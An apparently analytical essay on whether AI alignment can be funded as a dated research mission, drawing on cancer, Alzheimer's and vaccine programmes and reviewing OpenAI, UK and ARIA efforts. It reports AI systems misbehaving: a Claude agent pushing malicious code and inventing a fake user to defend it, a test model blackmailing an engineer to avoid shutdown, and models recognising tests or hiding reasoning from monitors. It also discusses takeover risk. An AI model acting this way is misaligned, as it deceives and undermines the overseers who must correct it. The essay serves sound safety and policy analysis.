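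By the end of 2025, doctors had two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, that clear a protein called amyloid from the brain and modestly slow Alzheimer's disease. In lecanemab's main trial, which enrolled about 1,800 people, patients on the drug had declined 27 per cent less after 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt a patient would notice it. Some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Regulators had cleared the first blood test to help with diagnosis. No drug had been shown to prevent the disease, and about seven million Americans had it.

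Whether the world missed the deadline depends on how the goal was worded. In 2013, ministers from the G8 countries set a goal of finding "a cure or a disease-modifying therapy" for dementia by 2025. Lecanemab arguably meets that description. The American plan's goal included prevention as well as an effective treatment, so it was not met.

Congress did not punish anyone when the National Alzheimer's Project was plainly going to miss its goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. In 2024 it extended the project and the yearly cost estimates to 2035. The extension sets an end date for the planning but does not itself promise a treatment by then. If anyone lost out, it was probably researchers on other aspects of ageing. Congress had reserved so much money for Alzheimer's that for several years the National Institute on Aging funded proposals on the disease with weaker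 review scores than it would accept on other subjects. But those losses came from the campaign's success in raising money, and would have been just as large had the goal been met.

### Why discoveries resist dates

Suppose a treatment depends on three steps that must be done in sequence, each taking three years on average. The total averages nine years, so a ten-year deadline might be reasonable for routine engineering. If every step took between 33 and 39 months, for example, even the slowest project would finish in nine years and nine months.

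Discoveries vary much more. A simple model assumes that the chance of success in any month stays the same however long people have been looking. The waiting times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, in which many waits are short and a few are very long. If there are n steps with an average wait of m years each, the chance of finishing all of them within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!], where x = t/m.

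For a ten-year deadline and three-year steps, x is 3.33, and the results are as follows.

| Steps in sequence | Average total | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Years needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 96% | 7 |
| 3 | 9 years | 65% | 16 |
| 5 | 15 years | 24% | 24 |

The three-step programme misses its deadline about one time in three, even if everyone works well and the planners estimated the averages correctly. Time already spent on a step doesn't shorten the expected wait, so after five fruitless years on the first step, the expected wait for that step is still three more years.

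More money can help if it pays for separate attempts. With two independent teams on every step, the average wait for the first success falls to 18 months, and the chance of completing five steps in ten years rises from 24 to 79 per cent. These gains are the case for funding a portfolio, but they depend on the teams being equally good and using different approaches. A field with few specialists may not have a second team.

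Real research is less orderly than the model because one discovery can make several steps unnecessary or reveal steps that nobody had listed. Drugs, for example, achieved some of what an HIV vaccine was meant to do. A step can also fail, as the cancer virus programme's search did. Anyone assessing a target date for a discovery, such as OpenAI's four-year goal for AI alignment, should first ask how many steps remain and what evidence supports that number.

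### What deadlines do to the work

The best evidence for dated goals comes from efforts to deliver things that already exist. The United Nations set the Millennium Development Goals, most of them with a 2015 deadline, to reduce poverty and early death. John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen, in *Change of Pace* (2018), estimated that at least 21 million more people were alive by 2015 than earlier trends predicted. Other researchers have found that some of the improvement began before the goals, so the goals may not account for all of it.

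In 2003 the World Health Organization promised to get HIV drugs to three million people in poorer countries by the end of 2005. It had reached about 1.3 million by then, and Jim Yong Kim, who led the effort, publicly apologised. The total reached three million about two years late. A miss like this does little damage to a programme, because everyone knows what remains to be done and can count how much they have done.

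Evidence on creative work is less encouraging. Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected more than 9,000 diary entries from 177 employees on creative projects at seven American companies. In *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), they reported that people were 45 per cent less likely to think creatively on days of extreme time pressure. The exceptions were mostly people who could concentrate on one problem and felt they were on a mission. Diaries can't prove that the pressure caused the difference, and time pressure on a single day is not much like the pressure of a twelve-year research goal.

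Hurry can also lower quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, a field where the quality of each result can be measured. The biologists finished work on the most promising proteins sooner but did it less well, apparently for fear that a rival would publish first. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved just before its legal deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although agency staff disputed some of the data. Neither study examined missions, and no study seems to have compared similar research programmes with and without a public deadline, so nobody knows how large either effect is for a mission.

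Critics predict that deadlines push managers towards safe work. The 2015 goal is a poor example, because von Eschenbach moved money towards new and unproven fields. The cases better fit the prediction that managers will redefine the goal. His institute switched its focus from deaths to survival rates within about two years, and the EU missions due in 2030 similarly count plans and sites. Redefining a goal is tempting because it does the manager no harm, and outsiders may not notice for years.

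A funder can make it harder to redefine success later by choosing the measure before the date and giving both to an outside evaluator. It can set firm dates for the things it controls, such as opening a trial or completing a sample bank. For the discovery, it could publish a range of likely dates and set a date for the evaluator to recommend whether to continue. Politicians seldom make such promises, presumably because they would raise less money, at least at first, than promising a cure by 2015.

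The United States could have chosen a more modest goal in 2003, when the National Cancer Policy Board, a group of outside experts, calculated that better prevention, mostly less smoking, could cut the cancer death rate by 29 per cent by 2015. The rate fell by about a sixth. If the National Cancer Institute had adopted that figure as its target, it would still have missed, but the public would have known by how much.

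## Programmes that have funded AI alignment as a mission

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what people intend. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the hardest part of this problem, but it broke up the team responsible ten months later. British public bodies have since started two programmes on related problems. Several writers have called for a new Manhattan Project, but no government has begun one for alignment.

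### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The team worked on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control such a system. Existing methods rely on people to supervise AI, for example by rating its answers, but people cannot reliably rate work they don't understand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

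OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use huge amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. First they needed a way to train the system, using other AI systems to help people judge its answers. They would then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, they would train some misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods caught them. This last step is a real test of the methods, but a method that catches deliberately misaligned models may still miss one that became misaligned by accident.

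OpenAI also defined success for the team, though only in a footnote, as producing evidence and arguments that convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety. That was more than Andrew von Eschenbach offered when he promised to end deaths from cancer, but OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether researchers were convinced. The programme had a goal, a target date and a budget, like a research mission, though strictly it was not one because a private company paid for it.

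OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate this. According to one source, it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Because the promise was tied to the 2023 total, it would also shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company acquired more. If that power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be little more than 1 per cent of the 2027 total.

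The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023. The researchers trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and used those labels, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. The small model stood in for a human supervisor and the large one for a superintelligence. On language tasks, the large model usually did better than the small one, though not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. This was encouraging, but the experiment did not test the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which the large model has aims of its own and hides them. The same month, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research, with support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

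Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never came close to getting its 20 per cent, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more.

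Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and wanted to put more effort into testing models under development than into theories about future ones. That could be a good reason to close the team, but it does not explain why the team had been short of resources beforehand. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not dispute the shortage.

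Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. One thought it had existed from the start. After Sutskever withdrew, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. A government mission can also lose its sponsor, as Britain's ageing mission did, but a legislature normally votes openly on public money.

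OpenAI still does alignment research but has reorganised it several times. In September 2024 it created a "mission alignment" team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AI benefit humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members elsewhere in early 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and its head of safety systems left. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company broke up another team that summer, which OpenAI disputes. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists further departures and cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation.

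Merging the teams may give alignment researchers better access to models and computing power, which the Superalignment team lacked. It also leaves one executive to choose between safety work and faster research when both need the same chips. The mid-2027 deadline is about seven months away.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic among the first backers. Researchers could win grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing time and advice from the institute's staff.

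The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two challenges: stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. The institute then breaks these challenges into questions for particular disciplines, which is a sensible way to make it easier for scientists from other fields to contribute. An economist, for example, can find a suitable problem without first learning the whole field.

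The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including whether making a system forget things helps. A Stanford team is working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

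In one Canadian project, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to use statistical tools designed for rare events to study AI failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI system does something dangerous no more than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million uses without a failure. Each of the four Canadian projects receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That may pay for a promising first result, but probably not for much more.

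The Alignment Project is closer to a well-designed targeted call than to a research mission, because it has no deadline and its 60 projects are not working towards a single shared target. Its largest effect may be on the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants, if they move their research towards alignment anyway, as unsuccessful Swedish applicants did with the topic of another call.

Sources differ on whether £27 million was the amount available or the amount awarded. In February 2026 the institute announced £12 million in new contributions on top of the original £15 million and described the total as available. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also calls the money "available". The UK AI Security Institute's later page, *The Alignment Project*, gives "over £27 million" as the amount awarded in the first round. The figure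 began as a sum of contributions, so it is safest to treat it as the amount raised. The awards may have come close to that total, since the resulting average of £450,000 a project is well within the permitted range.

The institute had promised to open a second round in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants. If the first round did use nearly all the money, that might explain the change.

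OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are also backers. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is one of the project's advisers. The cancer virus programme showed the risk of taking advice from people with a stake in the results. But the institute used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose the projects, and there is no sign that the companies influenced the awards. A more serious weakness is that the grants do not oblige these companies, the most likely users of the research, to adopt any of it.

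### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research for the British government, which modelled it on DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in systems such as power grids under a mathematical guarantee of safety. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked the guarantee.

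Suppose a power company wants AI to help balance its grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about weather and demand. They then write a specification, for example that the AI's decisions must not raise the yearly chance of a blackout by more than 1 in 10,000 compared with doing nothing. The AI designs a controller and supplies a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. A small, trusted program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and the gatekeeper blocks the controller if the check fails.

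This method still requires people to trust the model and the specification, though not the AI. The proof does not cover ice storms, for example, if the engineers forgot to include them.

Dalrymple divided the programme into tools for writing models and checking proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. Nine teams had funding to work on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

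In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its main call for the AI part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He thought it more likely than not that he would have funded none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the call immediately. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, explains in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from the AI part to the tools.

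ARIA then dropped a second round of applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had partly relied on the hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* concedes that progress has disproved this. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. It was also inviting more teams to apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each by the end of October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

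ARIA's managers have used the freedom that Mazzucato wants mission managers to have. They ended a funding call that no longer made sense after only a few conversations. This would have been much harder in the EU missions. ARIA also published its reasons, so outsiders can judge them.

But the goal has changed along with the projects. Dalrymple wanted to change how people deploy powerful AI, whereas the programme now mostly aims to protect software from attack. The new goal is useful and probably more achievable, but achieving it would not show that a gatekeeper can make a very capable AI system safe. Ammann also acknowledges that the tools will be more useful if the AI systems using them are aligned and reliable. She lists as an open question whether to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030, so the programme partly depends on other people's progress on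 alignment.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

The economist Samuel Hammond made one of the best-known proposals for a state-scale effort in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He wanted the US government to require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The government would also build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks and have its own computing power for sensitive tasks. Academics would get access to large models to study how the models work.

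Hammond sorted AI development into three tiers, much as governments sort biological laboratories:

- Green covered almost all existing products, which companies could go on developing freely.
- Orange covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Companies would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights private.
- Red covered the largest training runs, which companies could carry out only in government data centres.

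Hammond argued mainly that the government should build models well beyond what companies could afford, so that researchers would find the dangers years before such models were for sale. He accepted that this might produce the superintelligence people feared, but preferred that to happen under controlled conditions. The plan required the government to outspend the companies. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so several billion dollars would have bought a large lead in 2023.

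The same month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the best researchers to work on the technical problem. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion piece, later urged President Trump to start a Manhattan Project for controllable AI. It claimed that $200 billion was spent on training AI models in 2024, but that figure looks much more like total spending on data centres.

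Officials have invoked the Manhattan Project more often for building powerful AI than for controlling it. In November 2024, a US congressional commission proposed a Manhattan-style push to reach superhuman AI before rival countries. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that technology leaders including Schmidt warned against the idea. In November 2025, Trump compared his Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI.

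The US government came closest to a national alignment project in July 2025, when the White House's AI plan called for a DARPA-led programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan gave the programme no budget or deadline. Britain launched the Alignment Project a week later.

### The money beside spending on AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on the sum of figures Fortune reported in October. Some of it is unrelated to AI, but much of it pays for the data centres that train and run AI models. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend as much as each of the safety sums, at about $1.34 to the pound.

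| Sum | In dollars | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, total raised | $36 million | 26 minutes |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | $79 million | 56 minutes |
| Resolution, a non-profit, largest possible grant | $160 million | 2 hours |
| Coefficient Giving, expected AI safety grants in 2026 | $1 billion | 12 hours |
| Manhattan Project, by Hammond's estimate | $24 billion | 12 days |

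Several billion dollars would no longer put a government ahead of the companies, so Hammond's plan would need either far more money or a law requiring companies to hand over some of their computing power. The table leaves out alignment research inside the AI companies, which may be larger than either British programme. A small share of spending also doesn't prove that alignment has too little money, because a good theorist costs much less than a data centre.

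The biggest outside funder is now a philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. These figures include security and training new people for the field. Alignment research itself probably receives far less than these totals, since Transformer counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

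Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution started only in June. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power it needs. The firm part alone is about three times what the Alignment Project raised. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, far less than Britain's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund needed.

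Resolution has set no date for solving alignment, and it would consider it useful to learn why the problem is hard. It pays well above normal university and non-profit salaries, and Coefficient Giving thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, some of the new money will probably raise salaries, as Goolsbee found when American research budgets grew quickly. Resolution hopes to get around the shortage by having AI systems do part of the theoretical work, as the Superalignment team planned in 2023.

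## Whether "solve alignment" can be a fundable mission

A funder could state the goal as "By 2031, developers will be able to make any AI system, however capable, pursue what people intend." This has a date and sounds like one clear aim. Earlier missions suggest six conditions to check before funding it. People should be able to agree on whether the mission has succeeded, and managers need a way to measure progress toward it. The science should be mature enough for planners to list the possible routes, and there should be several. Outside researchers must be able to study the systems, and the funder should have some control over the date. "Solve alignment" has several routes, but it fails or only partly meets the other five conditions.

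### Whether anyone could tell

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) contains one of the more careful descriptions of the goal. He wants developers to control an AI system's motives well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even in situations where that behaviour would succeed, which he calls "dangerous inputs". His plan begins by getting the system to follow instructions on safe inputs.

Nobody can safely run the final test of whether alignment has been solved. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage a bank's payments. It can test the agent in a fake bank for months, but if the agent never steals, it may be honest or it may have worked out that the bank is fake. Only letting it work at a real bank would show which is true, and a failure there would lose real money. With a superintelligence, a failure might mean losing control for good, whereas NASA could have tried again if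 its first Moon landing had failed.

Experts already disagree about results from much weaker systems. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a cybersecurity challenge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on the public site GitHub and, when the software's maintainer got in the way, invented a user to argue that the code was reasonable. Newer Claude models behaved better, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the training had improved or the models had become better at noticing tests. A mission's funder would have to know which explanation is right before counting the change as progress.

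Even complete agreement about how well today's models are aligned would not settle the matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

### Measuring progress before then

The best recent evidence on measurement comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, a system about to be shut down discovers an affair that it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible for the shutdown. An older Claude model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests.

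The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained why the AI resisted lowered it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, and it made the remaining misbehaviour harder to find because the test no longer caught it.

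Training on a different set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same test score with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. A funder who paid by test score would have rewarded both methods equally, even though the first had mostly taught the model to pass the test.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in a lecture that AI systems can notice they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). The Human Genome Project didn't have this problem when it counted finished bases, because counting DNA doesn't change it.

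Companies' overall judgements of risk are also hard to use as a measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A commentary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It adds that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top to be told apart.

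METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment part of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's report, but this doubt matters a great deal for a mission, because a manager can't decide when to stop or change course using a measure that might come out low whether or not the risk is low.

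### How mature the science is

Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale for the difficulty of alignment, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science), to impossible. Engineers built useful steam engines by trial and error, long before physicists could explain them. If alignment is like that, companies may manage it through ordinary engineering, and a government mostly needs to make sure they do the work. If it is like Apollo, a large mission makes sense. If it is like P versus NP, setting a deadline would repeat the mistake of the War on Cancer. Nobody knows where alignment falls on the scale, and the case for a mission is good only in the middle.

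Recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, suggests that alignment is harder than Apollo was in 1961. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now works mainly on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

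*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers studying a Claude model's awareness of being tested found that a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found training methods that work without fully understanding why. This is useful engineering, but like the early steam engine, it seems to have come before the theory that would explain it.

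The systems also change while researchers study them, whereas Apollo's engineers knew in advance how far away the Moon would be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could therefore work this year and fail next year.

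### Several routes, but no good way to choose

The UK AI Security Institute wants answers to questions ranging from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so a funder could easily fill a portfolio. The funder would also need to back several approaches, since according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

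Suppose an alignment mission backs four approaches, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 76 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for Operation Warp Speed's vaccines. But Warp Speed had clinical trials to show which vaccines worked. Suppose the tests for alignment pass every approach that works and half of those that don't. Out of 100 approaches, the 30 that work would pass, but so would 35 of the other 70, so an approach that passed would have only a 46 per cent chance of working.

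If better tests let through only a tenth of the failures, that chance would rise to 81 per cent. Adding a fifth approach would raise the chance that something works from 76 to 83 per cent, but wouldn't help anyone identify what works. At least on these invented numbers, a funder should spend heavily on tests before adding more approaches. Vaccines are also an imperfect comparison because alignment methods can be combined. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of several kinds of training added up, so a mission might succeed by combining partial methods even if no single one was enough.

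### Who can study the systems

A university cannot buy an AI company's unreleased model the way it can buy a sequencing machine. Access has improved in the past few months, at least for one evaluator at one company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, computers and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company cannot veto their risk analysis.

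Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other scientists would most want to see it.

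Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, calls for investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists outside the companies know too little to take part properly in discussions about safety standards. A professor with a mission grant would usually have less access than METR. The professor could still study small or openly available models, but the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

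### Who sets the date

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over by late 2029. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later he put the risk of a takeover within the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down.

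These are one researcher's estimates, and experts have a poor record of forecasting research. But they show how a deadline for alignment differs from one for curing cancer, where a late result still saves lives. Suppose the chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three every year, which Christiano did not claim. Research that took 18 months would then have about a 54 per cent chance of finishing in time. A three-year project would have a 30 per cent chance, and a ten-year project less than 2 per cent. A funder who believed anything like this would want useful results early, even if they solved less of the problem.

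AI may also speed up the research that produces more capable AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the real deadline for solving alignment could move earlier after a funder has set a target date.

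Only governments and the companies themselves can postpone that deadline. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks might take 6 to 12 months. He worries that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He admits that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training to improve safety, but neither has given anyone else control of the timetable.

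In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a dispute in which Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not he is right, a public mission would have to plan around a date that a company can change on its own.

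### The argument for a mission

Samuel Hammond and other supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI safety have relied most on the argument that the problem is urgent. If Christiano is even roughly right, scientists could be too slow to move into the field on their own. This is a strong reason to spend money quickly but a weaker reason to promise a solution, as the War on Cancer showed.

The field also looks small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking neural networks apart to see how they work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 work on a related approach that includes Nanda's. The cancer virus programme's contracts alone employed 2,290 people. But the AI safety estimates are rough and cover only two parts of the field, and they don't prove that the field lacks money.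 Scientists are expensive to move to a new topic, so a sudden increase in funding could go largely into the salaries of people already in the field.

The best argument for a mission is coordination, and Cotra makes most of that argument, though she doesn't call for a mission. She expects the industry to need shared technical standards, which companies cannot write until they know in detail what the others do and whether it works. Legal and commercial obstacles make private sharing between competitors very difficult, so researchers mostly learn from what rivals publish, which leaves out much of the practical detail. No single company has a good reason to pay for evidence that all of them can use. This is close to Arrow's argument for public research funding, and a grant to one laboratory would not solve the coordination problem.

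### The argument against

Carlsmith could answer critics who say that "solve alignment" is undefined by pointing to his own definition, which is a good guide for researchers. But a mission also needs a test that an outsider can apply, and nobody can safely run one in the situations he calls dangerous inputs.

The objection that people can game the measures has a better answer, which is to keep audits separate from training. Kutasov and colleagues found the weakness in their own training this way, and a mission could do the same if someone other than the developer held the audits. Cotra's reply goes further, since she thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature when companies do not yet make claims precise enough to check. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence.

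A mission might also commit too early to one approach. If a government had set out in 2023 to explain a large language model completely by 2030, its contractors would have had a strong incentive to continue even after the leading teams changed their minds. Nanda proposes testing methods on practical tasks tied to a safety goal, so that researchers find out quickly when a simple method beats an elaborate one. ARIA has shown that a public funder can change direction too. But everyone could now make the opposite mistake and fund only work that produces useful results within 18 months. Nobody would then be ready if the practical methods stopped working on more capable models.

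Many alignment researchers worry most about the objection that their work makes AI more capable. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He intended it as alignment research, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. He argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI progress only modestly, since companies had other ways of getting much of the same benefit. That seems plausible for one technique, but it would be harder to argue for a mission that built an automated alignment researcher, because a system that can design alignment experiments can probably design other AI experiments too.

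Amodei's more general reply is that a safety-minded company has far more influence over the industry when it is among the leaders, so good alignment work and commercial success can support each other. This gives Anthropic a reason to pursue both. A government has less need to, because it can influence companies through law. It could also refuse to fund projects whose main effect would be to make models more capable.

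### Three missions with a test

The objections apply much less to narrower goals. The three below are examples, and a funder would need to adjust the numbers after a pilot. In each case, the companies should neither choose nor pay the evaluator.

The quickest mission would be to gather evidence, based on Cotra's proposal. By mid-2028, each leading AI company would have published a common set of experiments on whether its strongest models try to escape human control. The test is whether a team at a different company can repeat the experiments from the published description and explain any important difference in the results. If, in two consecutive rounds, companies redact most of the evidence that the evaluator considers most informative, the funder should stop and tell the legislature that voluntary access has failed. Success would not change the risk itself, but people would know more about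 its size.

A monitoring mission would aim, by the end of 2028, to catch misbehaviour by models that do not write out their reasoning. The evaluator would train some models to misbehave in secret, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask the research teams to find the bad behaviour from the models' internal activity. A monitor would have to catch 299 cases in a row for the evaluator to be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of them, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. It should also raise no more than one false alarm in 10,000 tasks, which would still give staff up to 100 false alarms to check per million tasks.

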